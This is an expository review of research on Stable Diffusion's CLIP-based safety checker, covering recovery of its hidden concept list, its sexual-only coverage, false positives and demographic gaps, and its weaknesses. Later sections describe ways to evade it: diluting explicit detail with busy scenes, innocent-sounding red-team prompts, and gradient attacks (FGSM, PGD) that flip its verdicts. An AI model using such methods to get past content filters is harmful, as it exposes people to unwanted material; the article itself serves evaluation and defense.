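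An attacker can also search for the text directly, without training a model. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, started from random tokens and changed them step by step, using the encoder's gradients to raise the similarity to the target embedding. On 100 COCO captions, with the same CLIP ViT-L/14, the reconstructions reached an average similarity of 0.89 but contained only 34.4 percent of the original words, mostly in the wrong order. Captions are much longer than the checker's concepts, so the method may do better on two-word phrases. The result confirms that a largely wrong text can still have a high similarity to the target.

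Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, found an even clearer case of a more accurate text having a less similar embedding. Their method, ZSinvert, has a language model suggest the next word and keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then searches again among paraphrases of the best result. The search relies on similar texts having similar embeddings, which also helped Rando and colleagues. At the end, a separately trained model corrects the wording without seeing the target embedding. For one encoder, this correction raised the overlap with the original words from about 32 to 54 on a scale of 100, while the cosine similarity to the target fell from 0.94 to 0.87. An analyst who picks the guess with the highest similarity can therefore pick the wrong one, unless the similarity reaches 1.

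ZSinvert took about 90 seconds per text on one graphics card and needed no new training for each encoder. Vec2text needs much more computation to set up. When Elaasar and Lopes adapted it to an OpenAI embedding model in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), training took more than 61 hours on five graphics cards. It then recovered 47.4 percent of short health-related instructions exactly and 24.5 percent of general ones. These rates are well below the earlier 92 percent, but the texts and settings were different, so the gap doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. For a list like the checker's, an attacker would still do best to start with a dictionary and could use the other methods for whatever it missed. Encoding each proposed phrase again would show whether it was exactly right.

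Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't always need to know which encoder produced the embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, where the attacker can apply the usual inversion methods. But vec2vec learns from the overall shape of a large collection, and they normally trained it on a million embeddings from each model. The safety checker stores only 20, which is almost certainly far too few, so its concepts would have been much harder to recover if its encoder had remained unknown.

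## What does the checker cover, and what does it leave out?

All 17 unsafe concepts describe nudity or sex. None describes blood, weapons, self-injury, hate symbols or real people, so pictures of these, including realistic fake photographs of politicians, pass unless they also score as sexual. A better image encoder or better thresholds would not change this, because the checker compares pictures only with the phrases on its list.

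### What passed in the tests

Rando and colleagues generated pictures on several such subjects with the checker switched on. The checker allowed pictures of bloody killings, scenes of extreme suffering without violence, and realistic pictures of well-known people in absurd situations. They reported no tests for hate symbols or self-harm, so the evidence for those subjects is the recovered list.

The gap remained when people used the checker with later generators. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) shows violent and disturbing pictures that Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, produced with the checker active. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) roughly indicates how often the original model produces such pictures. On a test set of harmful content, two other detectors together flagged 31.3 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures in the violence category, 29.9 percent in shocking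 content, 23.5 percent in illegal activity and 19.9 percent in self-harm. One of the two detectors, Q16, is known to flag harmless pictures, so these rates may be too high.

The checker sometimes blacks out pictures in categories it doesn't cover. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used three classifiers to judge images from prompts designed to provoke unsafe output. For prompts about hate, the checker flagged images at an average rate of 0.27, about twice Q16's 0.14, although Q16 is the one meant to detect hateful pictures. The checker has no concept for hate, so it must have matched those images, correctly or not, to one of its sexual phrases. Someone who counted the blacked-out images without knowing the checker's list of concepts could have concluded that it was good at detecting hate.

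### Violence against children

The special-care rule makes the checker stricter with pictures of children, but only for sexual content. Suppose a picture shows an injured child, and its similarity to each of the 17 unsafe concepts is 0.12. The lowest threshold is 0.18, so the picture's highest score is −0.06. The special-care match raises this to −0.05, which is still negative, so the picture passes. Rando and colleagues confirmed that violent pictures of children got through.

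The developers had evidently thought about children, since the checker applies a stricter test to pictures that resemble a child. If they had added a concept for violence to the list, the same rule would have covered it without any change to the program.

### UnsafeBench and its 11 categories

Qu, Shen and colleagues compared the checker with seven other image classifiers in *UnsafeBench* (2024), which appeared at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025. They took 11 categories of unsafe image from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They compiled 158 keywords from the policy's definitions and a language model's examples, then used them to search LAION-5B for real-world images and Lexica for AI-generated ones, most of them made with Stable Diffusion.

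The search yielded 12,932 images. Two of the researchers labeled each one as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third also labeled it when they disagreed. The researchers discarded 2,786 unusable images, which left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. Each unsafe image went into a single category, so a picture with both nudity and gore counts only under the more prominent one. Although the annotators worked from the same written definitions, they often disagreed about what was unsafe. Their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

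Qu and colleagues read each classifier's documentation and examined its training data to find out which categories it covers, then scored it only in those categories. The checker therefore has a score for sexual content and blanks for the other ten categories. A blank means that they considered the test inapplicable, not that the checker scored zero.

| Classifier | Basis for its decisions | Categories covered, out of 11 |
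|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 17 phrases encoded with CLIP | 1: sexual |
| NudeNet | Network trained on about 160,000 images | 1: sexual |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP plus a network trained on web images | 2: sexual, harassment |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP plus five classifiers trained on 800 AI-generated images | 5: sexual, violence, shocking, hate, politics |
| Q16 | CLIP plus two vectors learned from rated photographs | 9: all except sexual and spam |
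| GPT-4V, LLaVA, InstructBLIP | General models that read images and text | 11 |

Unlike the rest, the three general models judged each picture using a written definition of "unsafe" that the researchers supplied. An operator can change what such a model covers by rewriting the definition, without finding new vectors or training anything. The wording affects performance, though. GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.61 when the instruction contained no definitions and 0.68 or 0.71 when it did. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags.

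A blank in the study means that a classifier's makers did not intend it to cover that category, but the classifier may still detect it. Q16, for example, has a blank for sexual content. But in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) ran it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and it picked out nudity as well as violence and hate symbols.

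An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), instead tested the checker on five kinds of unsafe image together: sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. According to the figures that El Khader and colleagues reproduce, the checker had a recall of 0.52 and an F1 score of 0.55, against 0.59 for the original Q16 and 0.82 for MultiHeaded. This comparison is more useful for someone who wants a single filter for all five kinds. It is a poor measure of how well the checker recognizes sexual images, because the recall also counts every violent or hateful picture that the checker had no concept for. MultiHeaded also had an advantage because its training pictures, like the test pictures, came from image generators.

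### Covering a category and detecting it

A classifier can cover a category and still perform badly on it. In *UnsafeBench*, Q16 had an F1 score of 0.65 for violence but 0.48 for self-harm. GPT-4V, the best classifier overall, scored 0.74 for violence and 0.42 for hate, and it missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

Newer models vary even more. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guard models, which are trained to judge whether content is safe, on pictures without accompanying text. LlamaGuard3-Vision had an F1 score of 0.19 for violence and 0.0025 for weapons, so it missed almost every weapon. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues collected 5,439 harmful AI-generated images and 6,000 harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 86 percent of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the harmless ones. Q16 caught 41 percent of the harmful images, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 4 percent.

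Researchers often combine two narrow classifiers, usually NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for most other unsafe content. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.665 for this pair across the categories it covers. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses the two this way, although it calls both "legacy detectors". A company using Stable Diffusion could have paired the safety checker with Q16, provided it knew that the checker screened only for sexual content.

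### Would more concepts widen the coverage?

Adding a concept such as "blood" is easy, but it can only increase the number of black squares, because a single match blocks a picture. Whether it is worth adding depends on how many of the newly blocked pictures the developer wanted to stop.

Schramowski and colleagues tested something close to this when they built Q16. They wrote one sentence for pictures of something positive and one for pictures of something negative, encoded both with CLIP, and assigned each picture to the sentence with the higher cosine similarity. On photographs that 2,716 people had rated as morally good or bad, the method recognized harmless pictures well but missed many of the bad ones. It was about as accurate as an older kind of network with one layer trained on the same collection, which reached about 80 percent.

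A training program then adjusted the two sentence vectors directly, leaving both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. Accuracy rose above 90 percent with only 60 labeled photographs, and the best model reached 96.3 percent with the full training set of 1,506. CLIP's image embeddings evidently contained the necessary information, and the hand-written sentences were a poor way to extract it.

The result may not carry over fully to the checker, because "something negative" is much vaguer than "blood" or "corpse", and a concrete word might work better without training. Learned vectors would also have made the hidden list harder to read, because they don't correspond to any phrase and a dictionary attack could at best have found words near them.

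Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. On ImageNet, Q16 flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million pictures, including 797 of gas masks, 783 of guillotines and 397 of spiders. Schramowski and colleagues deliberately set it to flag too much because they wanted a person to review the results, and they advised against deleting pictures based on its flags alone. The safety checker blacks out pictures without review, so the same error rate would be harder to accept.

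Qu and colleagues tried to cover all 11 categories with CLIP ViT-L/14, the checker's own encoder. They trained a small network for each category on the image embeddings, and together the networks had an F1 score of 0.859 on UnsafeBench pictures held back from training. A second version, which used learned text vectors for each category much as Q16 does, scored 0.687. Both versions did worse on two outside collections that mix safe and unsafe pictures. The networks scored 0.365 and 0.654, and the learned vectors scored 0.623 and 0.500.

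The averages over all five outside collections are higher, at 0.752 and 0.802. But the researchers describe the other three collections as consisting only of pornography, self-harm or violent behavior, so a classifier that flagged every picture would get a perfect score on them.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) describes a more recent design that keeps the fixed phrases but uses them differently. It uses CLIP to encode one word for each of seven kinds of harm, such as "wound" for self-harm. These vectors only help to locate relevant parts of the half-finished image, and a network trained on labeled examples then classifies the image. The system matched the accuracy of filters that inspect finished images.

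A few extra phrases would probably have caught some of the gore that passed in 2022, but evidence suggests that reliable detection across many categories requires labeled pictures, which the checker's developers had avoided collecting. Deceptive pictures of real people are harder to detect because deception depends on whether the event happened and how someone presents the picture, neither of which is visible in the pixels. A concept for a politician's name would also block portraits that aren't deceptive. Even GPT-4V scored only 0.42 for deception on AI-generated images.

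### Was the narrow scope a reasonable choice?

There are good reasons to start with sexual content. The model card warned that the training data contained adult material, and people agree more easily on whether a picture shows nudity than on whether it is shocking or hateful. A filter that blocked violence would also have blocked many war photographs, history paintings and scenes for horror films. The developers may have preferred a filter with one clear task, but they never explained their choice.

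Tools with broader coverage existed at the time. Schramowski and colleagues published Q16 in February 2022, six months before the public release of Stable Diffusion, and their code later used the same CLIP model as the checker by default. A program could therefore have applied both tests to a single image embedding with almost no extra computation. It isn't known whether the developers considered Q16 or the violence-detection files in the copy of LAION's repository. Q16's false alarms would have been a sensible reason to leave it out.

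Not telling deployers what the checker covered is much harder to defend. The name "safety checker" suggested something broader than a nudity filter. One sentence saying that the checker ignored violence would have been enough for a company to know it needed a second filter, and would not have exposed anyone to explicit words. Rando and colleagues argue that without documentation, application developers could not judge the risks or take further precautions. They also consider the checker probably unsuitable for applications that need high safety standards.

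The researchers shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had integrated the model into Hugging Face's software. Both groups acknowledged that the filter was "far from perfect", but the paper doesn't record whether they meant the narrow scope, the errors on sexual images or both. In 2024, El Khader and colleagues wrote that the developers had not stated which concepts triggered the filter, although by then anyone who read the research could find the list. *InGuard* (2026) describes the checker simply as a filter for sexual content. It adds that such detectors have different targets, so anyone who needs to stop gore has to test for it separately.

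## How accurate is it on the sexual content it targets?

The safety checker recognizes most sexual pictures. In one large comparison, it did better than several classifiers trained for the task. But it also blocks some harmless pictures, including photographs of donuts, and it often misses nudity that takes up only a small part of a busy scene.

### Scores on labeled pictures

In UnsafeBench, a large comparison, Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on real-world and AI-generated pictures they had labeled by hand. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores for sexual content.

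| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |

Only GPT-4V had a higher overall score, and it took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. The checker uses a short list of phrases and hand-set thresholds, yet it beat NudeNet and NSFW_Detector at detecting sexual content in both kinds of image without any training for the task.

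The scores on AI-generated images matter most, because the checker's job is to screen generated pictures. It came fifth of the seven on those. The test may be a little unfair to the checker, because most of the AI-generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion, and some may have passed the checker before their makers posted them. That filtering would have removed pictures the checker blocks, so the ones it misses would make up a larger share of the test.

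Qu and colleagues grouped the sexual pictures that the checker, NudeNet and NSFW_Detector had missed. Among the AI-generated ones, many were nudes in an artistic style or grids of four or nine small pictures. They then turned real photographs into imitation oil paintings and grids. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 failed more often as the style got stronger and the grid got finer. They did not run this experiment on the checker, but grids are probably hard for it too, because it shrinks every image to 224 pixels across, which leaves each picture in a three-by-three grid about 75 pixels across. Qu and colleagues counted the artistic nudes as unsafe, but acknowledged that whether they should be is an open question.

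An F1 score of 0.785 doesn't show whether a classifier more often misses sexual pictures or flags other pictures by mistake. A classifier would score about 0.785 if it caught 90 percent of sexual pictures and 70 percent of the pictures it flagged were sexual, or if those figures were 70 percent and 89 percent.

Small differences in the table, such as the checker's lead of 0.005 over LLaVA, are not evidence that one model is better, because the same model's score can vary by much more between tests. *KidsNanny* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.767 for ShieldGemma-2, a newer classifier from Google, on UnsafeBench's sexual images. ShieldGemma-2's own developers had reported 0.642. The gap may come from the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the selection of images.

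The checker scored higher on an easier test. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, ran it on a 2017 collection of images with only two labels, "safe" and "adult". Its accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was 94.0 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for a safety checker from LAION and 97.8 to 99.1 percent for networks trained on pictures from the same collection.

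Akyon and Temizel concluded that such collections no longer separate good classifiers from very good ones, and that researchers needed finer labels. They gave the example of the label "sexy", which includes bikinis, lingerie and explicit nudity in one collection but excludes explicit nudity in another. A classifier's error rate therefore depends partly on how the people who labeled the pictures defined each label.

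### Harmless pictures that it blocks

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measures how often the checker blocks harmless pictures. The paper calls the checker "CLIP-distance" and runs it on three sets of pictures that it treats as safe, so every flag counts as a false positive. Two of the sets show people: 11,106 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which Google gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from COCO. The third set, a control, has 11,685 pictures without people.

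The checker flagged 1.12 percent of the pictures without people, 1.24 percent of COCO and 4.68 percent of GCC. The first two rates are close, so the mere presence of a person doesn't seem to trigger the checker. Leu and colleagues suggest that GCC's rate is higher because its loose collection method let in more pictures that resemble sexual ones. Some of those might count as sexual under a strict policy, and if so, 4.68 percent overstates the error.

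Even if the checker wrongly blocks only about 1 percent of harmless pictures, those mistakes can account for most of the black squares that an ordinary user gets. Suppose 1 percent of the pictures someone generates are sexual, and the checker catches 80 percent of them and blocks 1.2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 pictures, it correctly blocks 80 and wrongly blocks about 119, so 60 percent of the black squares replace harmless pictures. If it wrongly blocks 4.7 percent, as on GCC, the share rises to 85 percent. This effect doesn't show up on UnsafeBench because about 40 percent of its pictures are unsafe, far more than most people would generate.

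Leu and colleagues also tested an ordinary image network and LAION's classifier, a small trained network that uses the same kind of CLIP encoder as the checker. On the control set, the checker flagged 131 pictures, the image network flagged 10, and LAION's classifier flagged one. But LAION's classifier did worse than the checker on pictures of people, flagging 7.5 percent of GCC and 2.1 percent of COCO. Training on labeled pictures had apparently made it less likely than the checker to flag objects but more likely to flag people.

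### Gender, skin tone and age

Other researchers had labeled the people in both sets by perceived gender and skin tone, and those in GCC also by age. Leu and colleagues used only pictures in which everyone had the same label. These are the checker's false positive rates.

| People in the picture | GCC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.55% | 1.25% |
| Men | 4.11% | 1.24% |
| Lighter skin | 5.19% | 1.59% |
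| Darker skin | 1.62% | 0.74% |
| Children (0–14) | 9.13% | no data |
| Young people (15–29) | 6.79% | no data |
| Adults (30–64) | 3.99% | no data |
| Seniors (65 and over) | 5.83% | no data |

The safety checker's gender gap is 1.4 percentage points on GCC and practically zero on COCO. LAION's classifier had a far larger gap on GCC, where it flagged 18.5 percent of the pictures of women and 0.7 percent of the pictures of men. The audit's main finding, that such classifiers flag women much more often, therefore applies mainly to LAION's classifier and only weakly to the safety checker.

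Skin tone made more difference to the checker than gender did, with gaps between skin tones of 3.6 points on GCC and 0.9 on COCO. Leu and colleagues urge caution because the sets contain about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin as of people with darker skin. Still, the gap is in the same direction in both sets, and the smaller groups contain more than 1,000 pictures each, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

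A lower false positive rate isn't necessarily an advantage for the group that has it. The checker may score pictures of people with darker skin lower against all 17 concepts, in which case it would also miss more sexual images of them. The audit can't show whether this happens, because Leu and colleagues chose not to measure false negatives. They knew of no reliable collection of sexual images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material.

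Children had the highest rate of any group, more than twice that of adults. In the audit's text, the checker's worst group is 15-to-29-year-olds, but in its results table it is children. The table is more reliable because its percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures, such as 68 of the 745 pictures of children. The text seems to have the checker and LAION's classifier swapped, since the classifier's rate is highest for 15-to-29-year-olds.

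Leu and colleagues could not explain why children had such a high rate. The special-care rule may be part of the reason, since it adds 0.01 to all 17 scores when a picture resembles one of three descriptions of children. This is an inference from the code, and the audit did not test it.

A rough calculation suggests the rule could have an effect of this size. Suppose harmless pictures' highest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.024, and 4.0 percent of them are above 0, the rate for pictures of adults. Adding 0.01 to every score would raise that share to 9.1 percent, the rate for pictures of children. The real spread may be different, and not every picture of a child matches a special-care concept.

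The special-care rule is probably not the only reason the checker flagged children more often than adults. Many of the blocked pictures of children showed babies who were undressed or in diapers, as did many of those flagged by the other two classifiers. The image network has no special-care rule, but it also flagged children almost three times as often as adults, though at much lower rates. Running the checker on the same pictures with the adjustment fixed at 0 could separate the two causes.

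The special-care rule could also contribute to the gender gap, because two of its three descriptions are of girls and none is of boys. The developers may have accepted extra false positives on pictures of children because letting through a sexual picture of a child is much more harmful than blacking out a baby picture.

### Food, a politician and abstract art

To find out which parts of a picture cause a block, Leu and colleagues used RISE, a method that hides random regions of a picture and records how the classifier's output changes. The important regions for the checker fell into four groups: women's faces, sausages, donuts and people eating. In pictures of donuts, the hole mattered most. In pictures of people eating, the checker's result depended mainly on the food, whereas the image network's depended on the mouth and face. The checker also blocked pictures of bananas. Neither of the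 other two classifiers flagged any of the pictures that showed only food.

Leu and colleagues believed that nobody had revealed the 17 concepts, and guessed that some of them were shaped like these foods. Rando and colleagues had published the list two years earlier. Six of the concepts are sexual body parts, which supports the guess.

In a small test by Rando and colleagues, the checker blocked eight of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit at a pool. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. All the blocked pictures they published exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also matched "uncensored" and "18+". CLIP may have learned the association from web pages where these labels appeared near pictures of Trump, but Rando and colleagues did not trace its origin.

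The checker also blocked two abstract images that a Twitter user had posted. Both matched the concept "nude" and a special-care concept. The special-care rule can therefore apply to a picture that shows no child, or even nothing recognizable.

One team developing a method for steering Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content needed a classifier to measure how well the method worked. It chose Q16 and NudeNet over the checker, whose false positive rate it considered too high for judging small changes to images. It still thought the checker suitable for warning users and for withholding pictures that might be inappropriate. However, the team counted only exposed genitals as inappropriate nudity, so it would have counted a topless figure as a false positive even if the checker had correctly matched it to one of its concepts.

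### Sexual pictures that it misses

Rando and colleagues found that the checker often fails to flag explicit pictures that also contain a lot of harmless detail, an effect they call dilution. CLIP's image encoder summarizes the whole picture in one vector, so the harmless detail makes that vector less similar to the unsafe concept.

Suppose a picture has two components, an explicit one and a harmless one. Alone, the explicit component would have a similarity of 0.24 to a concept with a threshold of 0.19, and the harmless component would have a similarity of 0.12. The two components have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and all the vectors have length 1. If both contribute equally to the picture's embedding, its similarity to the concept is

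(0.24 + 0.12) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.20,

and the checker blocks the picture. If the harmless component has twice the weight, the similarity is

(0.24 + 2 × 0.12) / √(1 + 4 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.18,

and the picture passes. The explicit component is the same in both cases.

The real encoder doesn't add up components this neatly, but several studies of CLIP have found the same tendency with everyday objects. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), the more objects a picture contains, the further its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. With more than six to eight objects, the picture's embedding was no closer to those labels than random noise was.

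An object's size and position matter too. *DetailCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP became steadily worse at matching pictures to texts as the largest object took up less of the picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke embeddings down into their concepts. In a picture of a dog and a table, "dog" was among the strongest concepts when the dog was in the middle, but not when it was at the edge. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP barely located a person in pictures dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus.

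The checker's preprocessing shrinks the picture to a 224-pixel copy, which makes small figures even harder to detect. A figure a tenth of the picture's width is about 22 pixels wide in that copy, less than the width of two of the encoder's patches.

Dilution is a serious weakness in a safety filter because one explicit detail can make a picture unacceptable, however much ordinary scenery surrounds it. A user can cause this dilution without knowing the 17 concepts or deliberately changing individual pixels. Rando and colleagues found that, for one detailed scene they chose as an illustration, explicit images got past the checker about half the time.

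*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-sounding prompts that produced unsafe images. Five trained raters judged each of the roughly 1,500 images submitted. The checker flagged only 40 percent of the images that the raters considered unsafe. When it did flag an image, the raters agreed about 96 percent of the time.

The 40 percent figure includes violence, hate and stereotypes, which the checker was never meant to detect. But Quaye and colleagues' other figures set a minimum for the sexual images it missed. At least two raters labeled 805 of the images as sexual, while the checker flagged about 440 images of all kinds. Even if all the flagged images were among those 805, it missed at least two in five of them. A combination of commercial classifiers caught nearly all the unsafe images in this group, so most can't have been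 very hard to recognize.

The competition's images are atypical because the participants were looking for failures. Four of the five image generators were versions of Stable Diffusion, and the organizers had chosen generators with some safety filtering. If that filtering included the checker, it had already removed many of the images the checker recognizes. The miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower, as the UnsafeBench scores suggest.

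Much larger models have a similar problem. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied "context shifts," in which changes to the harmless parts of a picture cause a classifier to miss the explicit part. The researchers generated 36,000 unsafe images with varied surroundings. Individual classifiers missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual content.

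The study's abstract names GPT-4o and Google's Gemini as classifiers and doesn't mention the safety checker, so those percentages are not error rates for the checker. The study is relevant because it shows that distracting surroundings can make a classifier less accurate even if it doesn't compare a single vector with a list of phrases. The wide range of percentages also suggests that a classifier's design makes a large difference. Xie and colleagues then trained a language model on the failures, and its rewritten prompts made evasion up to six times as likely. The weakness also appeared in commercial image and video generators, including DALL·E 3 and Sora.

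### Possible remedies

The simplest change would be to lower the thresholds. In the example above, a threshold of 0.17 would catch the diluted picture, but it would also block more pictures of sausages, swimsuits and babies. If the special-care rule explains the children's rate, lowering every threshold by 0.01 could double the number of harmless pictures the checker blocks.

Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the picture into its components and checking each one separately. A small explicit figure would then fill most of its own crop, and the harmless surroundings would no longer dilute its score. Choosing the crops is difficult because there are so many possibilities. *DetailCLIP* notes that the number of possible rectangles grows with the fourth power of the picture's side length, because each rectangle has four edges. A 224-by-224-pixel picture contains about 635 million rectangles.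 *DetailCLIP* proposes a much smaller set of crops that still covers every possible object.

Checking just nine crops along with the whole picture means running the encoder ten times instead of once, and each check could raise a false alarm. If each had an independent 1.2 percent chance of doing so, the program would block about 11 percent of harmless pictures. The real figure would be lower because parts of the same picture resemble one another, but a close crop of a donut could easily score higher than a picture of the whole breakfast table. The developers would need to set new thresholds for crops and test them on labeled pictures.

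Rando and colleagues also suggest training CLIP further so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding, which would address the cause of dilution. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* reports that its adapted CLIP was better at recognizing several objects in one picture, without labeled training images. That method was used on everyday objects, though, and a version for sexual content would probably need sexually explicit images.

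Rando and colleagues also mention filters that check the prompt, which DALL·E already used. The size of an explicit figure in the picture doesn't affect a text filter. But a text filter can't stop an explicit picture that results from a harmless prompt, and it can misjudge prompts. Quaye and colleagues ran two text classifiers on the competition's prompts, nearly half of which the raters considered unsafe. Perspective API, a widely available classifier for abusive language, flagged almost none of them. The other caught about 61 percent of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 48 percent of the safe ones. Participants had deliberately written prompts that sounded innocent, so both classifiers would probably do better with blunt requests.

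## What does the open design imply for someone with full access?

A busy background can accidentally hide an explicit detail from the checker. Someone with the checker's code and weights can also cause errors deliberately, by calculating slight changes to an image that will reverse the checker's verdict. When Qu and colleagues tried this, the strongest of their three methods reversed every correct verdict in their samples. That method didn't require knowing the words behind the 17 unsafe concepts, so keeping them secret gave no protection against it.

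### Who would need to fool the checker

People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can turn the safety checker off, so they have no need to fool it. The checker can still spare people pictures they don't want to see. For that purpose, it has to make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but it doesn't need to resist attacks.

A company that runs the model on its own servers controls the program, and users receive only the pictures that pass the checker. But if the company relies on the public checker, an attacker can download an exact copy, with the same encoder, vectors and thresholds, and test attempts on their own computer. The company may then see only the attempt that works. Without a copy, the attacker has to send each attempt to the server, where the company can notice the failures and close the account.

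Many users would still have little reason to try the attack, since they could run the open model at home. It is more attractive if the service offers something they can't get at home, such as more computing power, an unreleased model or an audience for the pictures. Some attackers may also want the opposite error, such as getting another person's harmless picture blocked.

### Why tiny changes can reverse a verdict

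The similarities behind the checker's scores vary smoothly with the pixels, even though the checker rounds the scores to three decimals and gives only a yes or a no. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute the gradient, which is the rate at which a score rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The encoder receives a small copy of the picture with 224 × 224 pixels and three color values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all.

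For small changes δ₁, δ₂, … to these values, the score changes by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g₁, g₂, … are the rates. Suppose every rate is either 0.0001 or −0.0001, and no pixel value may change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that it lowers the score, the effects add up to

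150,528 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.15.

If the directions are random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the typical total is only

√150,528 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0004.

The checker's margins are small by comparison. A similarity of 0.25 to a concept is a strong match, but if the threshold is 0.19, it is only 0.06 above the cutoff. The coordinated changes could lower the similarity by 0.15, more than twice that margin, while the random ones would lower it by only about 1/150 of the margin. The special-care adjustment of 0.01 would hardly matter against the coordinated changes.

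The rate of 0.0001 is assumed, but the ratio between the two totals doesn't depend on it. Coordinated changes have about 388 times the effect of random ones as long as all the rates are similar. If a few pixels mattered far more than the rest, the ratio would be lower.

This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper starts with linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. The more inputs such a classifier has, the more a coordinated change can shift its output, even if the change to each input stays equally small. Images are easy targets because they contain many pixel values, each of which is an input.

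*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved a similar result for changes measured by their overall length instead of by the largest change to any one input. To reverse the decision of a linear classifier with d inputs, a random change has to be about √d times as long as the best-aimed one. The paper also considered an attacker who can aim only within a small, randomly chosen set of directions. With 1 percent of the directions, the attacker needs a change only 10 times as long as the best-aimed one. In the example above, this attacker could shift the score by about 0.015, roughly 40 times as much as random noise of the same length.

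The checker's comparison of an embedding with a stored vector is nearly linear, but the encoder that produces the embedding is not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks respond in a strongly nonlinear way along the direction of an attack, even within a small change to the image. The response was more irregular in that direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the original image. The sums above are therefore only a rough guide to what an attacker can achieve.

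This irregularity hinders an attacker who computes the gradient once and takes a single large step, because the gradient may be quite different by the end of that step. The attacker can largely avoid the problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Qu and colleagues tested the safety checker and six other classifiers using UnsafeBench, their collection of labeled images. For each classifier, they drew three samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly, then altered the images without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01. They measured robust accuracy, the share of altered images that the classifier still classified correctly. They left out GPT-4V because attacks of this kind require gradients, which OpenAI doesn't make available.

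They compared random noise with three gradient-based attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. DeepFool also works in steps, but searches for the smallest change that alters the verdict. In each cell of the table, the first number is for real-world images and the second is for AI-generated ones.

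| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.069 |
| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.170 / 0.115 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.321 / 0.157 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.325 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.092 / 0.082 |
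| LLaVA | 0.945 / 0.959 | 0.784 / 0.648 | 0.712 / 0.587 | 0.458 / 0.469 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.621 / 0.648 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.163 / 0.324 |

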